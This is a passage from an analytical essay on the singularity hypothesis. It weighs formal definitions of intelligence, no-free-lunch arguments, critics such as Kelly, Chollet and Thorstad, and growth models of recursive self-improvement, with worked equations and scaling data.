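- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
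- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights cannot all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, the series 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if the rule is to add 2, but with 58 if the kth number is 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which fits the first four numbers equally well. Only 10 is correct on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's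 razor as a justification for the weights.

The formula shows that a general ranking of very different minds can be defined, and the ranking looks sensible for simple cases. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it excels in one environment, which has a tiny weight, and fails almost everywhere else. A crude program scores higher because it can learn a little in nearly every environment, even if it only keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter didn't know where humans would rank, but they suspected that people might not do especially well against some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing human senses.

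No program can work out K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Veness tried to turn the definition into a practical, approximate test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). The score also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, and changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents, as long as the language was simple, but they had no complete solution.

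A bigger problem for the singularity hypothesis is that a higher Υ does not imply superiority in all domains, because Υ is a weighted average and can rise while some abilities stay poor. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, chess could contribute at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the score, or about one part in 10³⁰¹, so an agent could lose every chess game and still outrank every human.

No agent can score above 1 on this scale, because the weights add up to no more than 1 and so do the rewards in any environment. A machine could therefore be a thousand times as intelligent as humans only if humans scored 0.001 or less. So even the best-known definition of intelligence as a single number does not give the singularity hypothesis a quantity that can grow without limit.

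### What "no free lunch" rules out

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning software Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready had published for search problems in 1997. Yudkowsky quoted and answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded.

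Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, set out the theorem exactly. There is a finite set of candidate solutions, and a function f gives each one a score. An algorithm examines candidates one at a time, never the same one twice, and knows nothing about f except the scores it has already seen. Then for any two algorithms a and b, any number of steps m, any performance measure c and any result k,

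Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))), where both sums run over all possible functions f.

Y(f, m, a) is the list of scores that algorithm a has obtained after m steps. The symbol δ equals 1 if the two things in its brackets are the same and 0 otherwise, so each side is a count of functions. Algorithm a gets the result k on exactly as many functions as algorithm b does.

For example, if there are four candidates and each scores 0 or 1, there are sixteen possible functions, or ways to assign the scores. Any algorithm that examines two candidates will find at least one 1 on twelve of the sixteen, whichever two it picks. Across all possible functions, the scores already seen contain no information about the others, so no method of choosing the next candidate is better than choosing at random.

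Real problems are different because similar solutions usually have similar scores. A bridge with a slightly thicker beam is about as strong as before. Igel and Toussaint explain that the theorem holds for a smaller set of equally likely functions only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling any function's scores among the candidates always produces a function in the set. They show that limiting how sharply scores can differ between neighbouring candidates breaks this condition, provided the limit excludes some of the shuffled functions. In the example with four candidates, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of functions are closed under permutation.

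Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the theorems were never meant to suggest that all problems are equally likely. He adds that unequal likelihoods don't by themselves favour any particular algorithm. An algorithm does well in the real world if it fits the problems it meets, and anyone who claims it will do well has to give a reason to expect that fit.

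In Wolpert's example, one scientist always chooses the theory that best predicts new data, and another always chooses the theory that predicts it worst. The two do equally well on average over all possible worlds. People still consider science worthwhile because they assume that the actual world has regularities that make the first method better.

Yudkowsky used coin tosses to show how one method can be more general than another in a world with regularities. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). For a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time, a program that always predicts 73 percent is the best possible. Laplace's rule will be almost as good after a couple of hundred tosses, and it can also learn about a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. A person can also notice when the sequence keeps repeating heads, tails,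 tails, which the rule cannot detect.

The theorem thus rules out a machine that is best at every conceivable problem. Good and Bostrom required only that a machine be better than humans at the things humans do or care about. The theorem also applies to human brains, and it does not rule out a machine that fits the same world better than they do.

### Kelly's many dimensions

In the 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. He doubted that anyone could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is poor at much else.

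Kelly granted that machines would exceed humans in many dimensions but predicted that "no one entity will do all we do better". He wrote that engineering trade-offs prevent a machine that does everything from matching specialised machines at each task. Industrial machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats the average person at everything that person does.

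*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, answers the first part of this with a baseball analogy. Running, throwing and hitting are separate skills, but every major-league centre fielder is better than the blogger at all three, so any of them can be called a better player without an overall score. Similarly, one mind surpasses another if it is ahead in every dimension, and neither surpasses the other if each is ahead in some. Machines could therefore surpass humans in all domains even if Kelly is right that intelligence is not one thing, though they would probably do so one domain at a time.

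Kelly's better point is the one about trade-offs, which Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer and Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, developed more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that a system with finite energy will do better on a few tasks than on many, and that spreading its energy over infinitely many tasks would leave almost nothing for each. They add that evolution and markets also reward specialists. They think humans seem general only because people cannot perceive their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary chess program.

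This is a good reason to expect the best chess machine to be a specialist. But a general system can surpass humans even if it loses to the best specialist machine in every field. People also care about only a finite number of tasks.

Software also avoids some of the trade-offs that limit physical machines. Adding a crane to a racing car makes it worse at racing, but a program can call a chess engine when it needs one and otherwise leave it unused. If engineers built a superhuman specialist for every known task and put them all behind one interface, users would have a single system that was superhuman at all of those tasks. It would then hardly matter whether one machine did everything or each task had its own machine, except on unfamiliar tasks for which nobody had built a specialist.

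Goldfeder and colleagues propose that AI research instead aim for a system that "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do". They reject the word "general", but their goal would do little to reassure anyone worried about being surpassed.

### Skill, learning and the environment

Chollet's 2017 essay also argued that a brain's intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human abilities. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary in which Chollet wrote that the environment, not the brain, is now the bottleneck, and that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation. On this view, a much better brain would achieve little by itself.

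Yudkowsky replied that human brains work in many environments that evolution never prepared them for. People can drive cars, fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon, while an octopus can do none of these. Human brains work on the Moon because the same physical laws apply there as on Earth and learning from experience still works. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners survive and reproduce, and people later used the same brains to develop physics.

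This is strong evidence that one learning system can master fields it was not specifically shaped for. But people needed language, writing and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge to reach the Moon, so the evidence is about brains together with a culture and does not fully answer Chollet.

Yudkowsky used the game of Go to argue that an AI could do without human culture. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a world champion in 2016, started from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and reached a far higher level than any human after three days of playing against itself. However, Go's rules are simple and complete, so a computer can play millions of games entirely in software. Kelly pointed out that discovering how cells age requires experiments on cells as well as thought. In fields like that, the environment limits how fast even a superior mind can learn.

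In December 2025 LeCun called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, responded publicly. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and the Boeing 747.

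Goldfeder and colleagues replied that people with limited time and memory can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a fair objection to the theoretical argument. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, but at one step per second would need about three million years to do what Moravec's brain-equivalent computer does in one second. Hassabis's examples of what people have invented are better evidence than the theoretical argument.

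By then Chollet had proposed a definition of his own. In Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, intelligence was already a "meta-skill", the ability to gain new skills. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) developed this into a formal definition, in which a system's intelligence is its efficiency at acquiring skills over a given range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

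difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

The numerator rises as the task differs more from what the system has encountered before. If two programs start with the same knowledge of chess and reach the same standard, but one needs a thousand games and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent. With enough practice or built-in knowledge, a system can become very skilled without being intelligent in this sense.

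Legg and Hutter had also considered efficiency, but they left computing resources out of their definition, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because it had a smaller brain. Their measure still favors fast learning, because an agent that learns slowly collects less reward, so the two definitions are closer than they look. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes the reasonable middle view that efficient learning is certainly a sign of intelligence but probably not the whole of it.

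Chollet's definition gives a number for a chosen range of tasks, and he called human intelligence general only in a limited sense. He also published ARC, a test made up of visual puzzles, though *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle. The latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), measures how few actions a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment.

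The definition matters for hardware extrapolation because more computing power and more data might raise skill without raising the efficiency of learning. But the claim that machines will surpass humans at everything is about skill. A machine that needed a million times as much practice as a person could still become better than people at everything it had practised, though it would remain weak wherever practice was scarce.

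### Correlated abilities in people and machines

The best evidence that intelligence is something like a single thing comes from human test scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well on one mental test usually did well on the others. He inferred that all intellectual activities share a common factor, which psychologists call *g*. It accounts for about 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people's scores in a typical set of tests. Legg and Hutter cite wide agreement that standard intelligence tests measure roughly the same thing and predict academic performance well.

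*g* describes differences among people, whose brains all have much the same design. Taller people tend to have longer arms and bigger feet, but an engineer can build a robot with long arms and tiny feet. Mental abilities that go together in people can likewise be separate in a machine. Deep Blue, an extreme case, could only play chess.

A common factor is not necessarily a quantity, either. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, draws on a 1997 argument by the psychologist Joel Michell. Lengths and masses are quantities because a larger amount is made up of smaller ones, and Michell thought psychologists had never shown this for the things they measured. An IQ score gives only a person's position relative to the average of a group, so an IQ of 140 is not twice an IQ of 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which corundum is one step above topaz and about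 twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

Ranking machines and people by intelligence is enough to establish whether machines have surpassed people. The singularity hypothesis also includes the claim that growth will accelerate, which requires measuring the size of each increase. Kelly asked several AI experts for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially and found none. Kurzweil told him that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so levels arrive at a steady rate. Moravec's chart had shown this pattern in chess ratings.

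Machine abilities will rise together only if something raises them all at once, and faster hardware is one candidate. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, who also questions the scales used to measure intelligence, has argued that speed alone does not increase it, using Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that most IQ tests have time limits, so a faster mind would score higher. He thought a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess, and said that a 1980s Intel processor could recognise live speech if it ran fast enough. The processor could do this only if someone had written the speech program. Extra time on a test also helps only with questions that a person could eventually answer.

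Yampolskiy's better argument, which was close to Good's, was that a machine superior in all domains would also be superior at AI research, so it could improve its successors. This would be circular as an argument that machines will become superior in all domains. But a machine superior only at AI research might be able to find and fix its own weaknesses in other domains, which would link its abilities even if they had little else in common.

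Such links affect the chance that machines are superior to humans in every domain. Suppose there are twenty domains and that by some date machines have a 95 percent chance of being superior in each. If the domains are independent, the chance of superiority in all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If machines are superior either in all of them or in none, the chance is 95 percent. The values in between depend on how the domains are linked. The table assumes that each outcome depends partly on one shared factor and that all the factors are normally distributed.

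| Correlation between domains | Chance of superiority in all twenty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 66% |
| 0.8 | 81% |
| 1 | 95% |

Kelly's trade-offs would lower the chance further. If strength in nineteen domains always meant weakness in the remaining one, and each domain was equally likely to be the weak one, machines would still have a 95 percent chance of superiority in any given domain but no chance of superiority in all twenty.

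The chance of superiority in every domain also depends on how many domains there are, and there is no official list. With a hundred independent domains, it falls to 0.6 percent. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains. With twenty independent domains, allowing one exception raises the chance from 36 to 74 percent, and allowing two raises it to 92 percent.

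This calculation requires the correlation between abilities across the possible futures of machines. The human *g* factor, which describes how abilities correlate across people, cannot supply it. The evidence has to come from AI systems, and researchers have since begun to measure how closely abilities correlate across models.

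## Self-improvement and the case that growth slows, 2010–2024

From 2010, philosophers who defended the singularity hypothesis relied less on chip trends and more on Good's feedback loop, in which machines design better machines. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) thought software was the biggest obstacle to human-level AI and concluded that "hardware extrapolation is not a good guide". He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not by 2100. He was mainly interested in what such machines would do next. Academic philosophers had mostly ignored the subject, but a symposium on his paper attracted 26 contributions, which he answered in *The Singularity: A Reply*.

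### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers argued that machines will match average human intelligence, that machines more intelligent than any human will follow within decades, and that those machines will lead to superintelligence within decades after that. He supported the second claim by pointing out that programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm once it works. Copying a human brain would be an exception, since a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent.

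The third step depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if a 10 percent gain leads to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent in total, because 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … is about 1.21. If the gains shrink more slowly, to 10 percent divided by the number of the generation, intelligence has no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase takes more than 10¹⁹ generations.

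Chalmers considered diminishing returns a serious obstacle but unlikely to stop self-improvement. He argued that small differences in design ability can produce large differences in results. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer when the average person of the 1930s designed nothing important. Thorstad replied that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also concerns skill at designing machines rather than intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Thorstad is right that one example cannot support a claim about dozens of future generations.

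Chalmers also showed that the argument needs only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and the others that people care about, rather than a single quantity called intelligence. He considered the strength of that link an open question. For example, a machine that programs very well might be no better than people at making peace, but it might be able to build another machine that is better at it.

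Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, doubted that abilities would improve themselves in this way. A system that gets better at recognising speech does not get better at designing learning algorithms as a result, and human researchers had made every improvement to the algorithms behind deep learning. That was a fair description in 2016, but AI systems have since taken over part of the research. Walsh still expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, but he thought people might have to program much of their ability "painfully" themselves, without runaway growth.

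### How strong the feedback has to be

The speed of a feedback loop depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. A simple equation describes this:

dI/dt = c × I^k

Here I is intelligence, t is time in years, c is a positive constant and k is the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by I gives the relative growth rate, c × I^(k−1). As intelligence rises, this rate falls if k is below 1, stays the same if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The table gives an example of each case. In all three, I starts at 1 and c is 0.1, so intelligence at first grows at a rate of 10 percent a year.

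| k | Solution | First three doublings take | Thousandfold growth takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | I = (1 + 0.05t)² | 8.3, 11.7 and 16.6 years | 612 years |
| 1 | I = e^(0.1t) | 6.9 years each | 69 years |
| 2 | I = 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years | 9.99 years, and I is infinite after 10 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the one before. Chalmers's steady 10 percent gains correspond to k = 1 if every generation takes the same time. If better designers also work faster, k is above 1.

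Intelligence would grow far beyond the human level whether k is slightly below or slightly above 1. With k = 0.9, thousandfold growth takes about 100 years. With k = 1.1, it takes about 50, and the curve becomes infinite at year 100, so only this second case is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Doubling c, the initial growth rate, halves all these times.

### Bostrom's ratio

The best-known model of the feedback loop is from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014):

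rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, explains that Bostrom expected optimization power to climb steeply after the "crossover", the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself. He thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, not decades.

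The guide uses Google to show how far an ordinary technology company is from crossover. Suppose Google's employees spend about 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, and the company makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use. This saves 0.05 percent of their working time, so Google produces its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast. A strong feedback loop would require the company's products to do most of its employees' work.

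Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, showed how much the growth of intelligence depends on recalcitrance, the effort needed for each further gain. If optimization power grows in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. In Bostrom's model, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months because he assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent needs only half as much effort to gain the next unit. The growth rate is then proportional to the square of intelligence (k = 2).

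Bostrom based this assumption on Moore's law and past improvements in software. He supposed that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort. Each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the last, so the effort per unit halves.

Thorstad objected that the effort had not been constant. He cited the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in 2020 that the chip industry had kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014 only by increasing its research effort about eighteen-fold, which meant that research productivity had fallen by the same factor. Thorstad concluded that recalcitrance had been rising.

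The eighteen-fold fall damages Bostrom's model less than this suggests. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled 21.5 times in those 43 years, roughly a three-million-fold increase. Each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the previous one but added twice as many transistors, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. Bostrom defined recalcitrance per unit, so for hardware it was still falling, though more slowly than he assumed. If effort grows in proportion to capacity, as he assumed, the corrected figures give a k of about 1.8 instead of 2.

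However, these figures are about transistors, and the model requires a measure of intelligence. Thorstad's other objection to Bostrom, that intelligence does not keep pace with hardware, is therefore more serious.

Benthall expected recalcitrance to rise for a different reason. He took prediction to be part of every kind of intelligence and listed the ways a system could improve at it. It could calculate more accurately, up to perfect accuracy, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. In his view it could not intelligently improve its starting assumptions, because those are by definition not learned from data. It could also collect better data, but not by thinking alone.

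Benthall is too strict about starting assumptions. Researchers try neural network designs with different built-in assumptions and keep the designs that learn best. A machine could do the same. His point about data is stronger and resembles Kelly's remark about ageing cells.

### Scarce software and plentiful hardware

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a version of Moravec's hardware argument that predicts human-level AI before 2060. They concluded, according to the summary in Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that an early singularity would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one.

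A late singularity could be more sudden because hardware gets cheaper while researchers look for the right program. Suppose they find it when a computer that can run it costs $1 million. A company with $100 million can then run 100 copies. If they find it twenty years later and the price has halved every two years, the same $100 million pays for 102,400 copies. When enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software arrives, the situation is usually called a "hardware overhang" (AI Impacts, *Hardware overhang*, 2018).

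The software lag that Lanier, Allen and Greaves expected was a good reason to distrust Kurzweil's dates, but the longer it lasts, the greater the jump when the software arrives.

Developers in fact used much of the surplus hardware along the way, because they improved AI by training larger and larger models. Something similar happened with knowledge. Bostrom had suggested that a human-level machine might quickly become much better by reading the whole internet. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why such a machine would not already have read most of it on the way to human level. Language models developed roughly as the commenter expected, training on much of the internet while still well below human level at most tasks.

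A surplus remains, however, because training a model takes far more computation than running it, as in Carlsmith's example of an image classifier. A company that has just trained a model can run very many copies of it on the same hardware.

Later writers argued that the feedback loop might not need new hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes AI systems that find better network designs, training methods and data for existing chips. Slow chip production would not delay such a loop, though the systems would still need computing time to test possible improvements.

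### Thinking faster and thinking better

More hardware can make a machine faster without making it more intelligent. Chalmers described a "speed explosion", an idea he traced to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computer designers need two years of work to double computer speed. If the designers are programs running on those computers, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and speed would become infinite after four years. Physical limits would stop the process earlier, but the computers could be extremely fast by then.

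Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagined a society of software minds in a virtual world whose computing power keeps growing, and asked whether any of them would become more intelligent. If the extra power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. If it is used to add inhabitants, the society may invent things faster, but no individual becomes more intelligent. If it speeds up only the minds, each has more time to think about every observation, and its decisions should improve, up to a limit set by the information it has.

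Extra hardware produces better thinking only if the program uses the extra calculations well. A chess program can use them to look further ahead, but Hutter noted that in complex learning problems, many algorithms level off short of the best possible result even with unlimited computing power. Researchers later found scaling laws that describe learning systems that keep improving over a very wide range of computing power.

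Hutter also thought that better algorithms would probably not cause an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of hardware, which contradicts Forethought's hypothesis. Small language models from 2024 that can run on a 2017 chip are evidence of large software gains, but they do not settle the disagreement because their developers trained them on many newer chips.

Speed can matter a great deal even without better thinking. A machine that thought no better than a person but a thousand times as fast would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. How much this would speed up research depends on how much of research is thinking.

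### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad gave five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow as fast as Chalmers and Bostrom expected. He called their growth assumptions "implausible" in a 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published version. The milder word fits his argument better, since he mainly tries to show that defenders of the singularity hypothesis have not proved their case.

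Thorstad began with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Few things grow exponentially or hyperbolically for long, but defenders of the singularity hypothesis expect machine intelligence to do so until it far exceeds human intelligence.

A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the very long run, as David Roodman found in 2020, so it would not be extraordinary for this growth to continue. This is a reason not to set the initial probability extremely low. But population growth was part of that long-run pattern, and world population stopped growing hyperbolically decades ago.

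Another commenter asked why rapid growth would need to last more than a few days. The reply was that a short burst might be like population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but did not break the continuity of history. The number of doublings matters more than the number of days, so ten doublings in a week would change more than two in a century.

Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compared research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s the US drug regulator approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending, but in the 2000s it approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991 developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad argued that AI researchers would face the same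 difficulty because it comes from the problem itself.

This is probably true, but whether progress slows also depends on how fast the effort grows. The commenter who raised Roodman's work noted that improvement can accelerate even if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last. For example, each doubling of the transistor count on chips took about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If the researchers were programs, doubling the computing power would allow twice as many of them to work, an increase of 100 percent. The number of human researchers cannot grow that fast. The calculation assumes that programs can do all the work and that nothing else slows them down.

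Bottlenecks, Thorstad's third reason, are what might hold them up. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the last tenth, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. With the nine-tenths running s times as fast,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/s).

If nine-tenths of a process runs ten times as fast and the remaining tenth doesn't speed up, the whole process runs 5.3 times as fast. A hundredfold speed-up of the same nine-tenths makes the whole 9.2 times as fast, and a thousandfold speed-up makes it 9.9 times as fast. Thorstad took this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who applied it to the parts of an algorithm. It also applies to research in which the slow part is an experiment, and to chip production, which requires mines, factories and power stations.

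The arithmetic shows only that a bottleneck limits the speed of research, whereas Thorstad wrote that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion. Research at ten times the present speed would still do a century's work in ten years. Researchers can also look for ways to shorten the slow part. If it shrank to one-hundredth of the process, the limit would rise to a hundred times the present speed. The argument is strongest against Bostrom's scenarios in which superintelligence emerges within hours or days.

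The fourth reason is that physical limits end every kind of rapid growth. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them onto a chip makes it harder to cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad also cited Theodore Modis, who warned that growth that looks exponential may turn out to be logistic.

A logistic curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential early on. At 1 percent of its ceiling, it still has 99 percent of its initial relative growth rate, and at 10 percent it has 90 percent. Extending an exponential trend indefinitely therefore ignores the serious possibility that growth will level off, but the early part of the curve does not show how high the ceiling is. If the ceiling for machine intelligence were ten thousand times the human level, the curve would still have 90 percent of its initial relative growth rate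 at a thousand times the human level. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the maximum level of intelligence. Walsh agreed that there is no reason to think humans are close to a limit but saw little reason to assume that it is far above them.

Thorstad's fifth reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in those fifty years. Thorstad asked anyone who believes this to explain what kind of intelligence they mean and why more of it would make a machine so powerful. This is a good objection to treating transistor counts as a measure of intelligence. He then used measurements of performance to show how ability depends on hardware.

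### Whether the gains were linear

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses decades of records for five tasks to compare performance with the computing power used. Within each task, every tenfold increase in computing power came with roughly the same gain in performance.

| Task | Measure | Change for ten times the computing power | Data points |
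|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | 104 |
| Temperature forecast three days ahead | Average error | −0.33 °F | 22 |
| Protein folding | Similarity to the real structure, 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 5 |
| Offshore oil exploration by BP | Share of exploratory wells that succeed | +43 percentage points | 33 |

Computing power accounted for 49 to 94 percent of the variation in performance. Thorstad concluded that exponential growth in computing has brought "at best" linear growth in ability. He challenged defenders of the singularity hypothesis to name a plausible measure of performance that has grown exponentially.

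The data have some weaknesses. The protein result is based on five systems. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four oil companies but had good enough data for only one, and they adjusted its results to account for oil becoming harder to find each year. Chess programmers improved their methods during the same decades that computers became faster. Thompson and colleagues cite a test in which a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched Kasparov. Some of the 242 points must therefore come from better software that happened to arrive alongside better hardware.

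A more basic problem is that three of the five measures could not have grown exponentially for long. A protein score cannot exceed 100, a drilling success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, and a forecast error cannot fall below zero. A system could become far better at the underlying task without a comparable improvement in its score.

The Elo ratings used for chess and Go have no maximum, but they are logarithmic. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's odds are

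odds = 10^(D/400),

counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and 800 points means a hundred to one. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies a program's odds against any fixed opponent by 10^(242/400), or about four. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019. That is a straight line on the Elo scale, but it means that the odds rose 24 percent a year and doubled about every 3.2 years. Measured by odds, chess ability grew exponentially.

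Walsh noted in 2016 that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers had similarly conceded that his argument would almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure of intelligence. Thorstad's linear trend in chess is the same effect in reverse, since he used a logarithmic scale.

Thorstad is still right that ability in chess grew more slowly than computing power. Ten times the computing power gave only four times the odds, so the odds grew roughly as computing power raised to the power 0.6. But this slower growth is still exponential if computing power grows exponentially. If computing power doubles every two years, its 0.6th power doubles about every 3.3 years. Thorstad also claimed that if intelligence grows less than proportionally to computing power, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.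 That is true if intelligence depends on the logarithm of computing power, but not if it depends on a power such as 0.6.

Weather forecasting supports Thorstad better than chess does. Degrees of error are a natural measure, and over decades of improvement each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the error by about the same amount. Measuring how many days ahead forecasters can predict gives a similar result. According to the regressions that Thompson and colleagues report, forecasting one day further ahead with the same average error takes about twenty times the computing power. Each further day requires roughly the same multiple, so exponential growth in computing power adds days at a steady rate.

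The choice of scale also affects the growth equation. If k is 1, the logarithm of intelligence grows in a straight line, as if k were 0. A change of scale can even create a point at which intelligence becomes infinite, though taking logarithms does not remove one from a hyperbolic curve. In Hutter's example, a chess program's intelligence I rises steadily, reaching 1, the value for perfect play, at time 1. Measured as 1/(1 − I) instead, its intelligence becomes infinite at time 1, although the program plays the same moves. Hutter thought the original scale more sensible.

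How much AI systems speed up AI research is a more useful measure of the feedback loop than any test score, because it can be measured in time. The commenter who discussed accelerating research also preferred to reason about the cost of a researcher's yearly output, without reference to intelligence. If AI made that output cheap enough, machines could do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people even if no single machine were orders of magnitude more intelligent.

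## How training turned computing power into ability, 2012–2026

Critics of the hardware forecasts had asked where the software would come from. After 2012, engineers could increasingly produce it by writing a fairly short learning program that derived the rest from a great deal of data. With this method, more computing power makes software better as well as faster, which revived the hardware argument.

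A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called parameters, start out random. During training, the computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this a huge number of times. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Nobody has to label the text, so almost anything people have written can serve as training data.

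The turning point came in 2012, when AlexNet, a network built by three researchers at the University of Toronto, won a contest in classifying photographs. The right category was missing from its five guesses for about 15 percent of the photographs, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Its design resembled networks that LeCun had built in the late 1980s to read handwritten digits. The Toronto group had improved the training method, but the biggest change was in scale. They trained AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled photographs in under a week, using two graphics cards made for video games.

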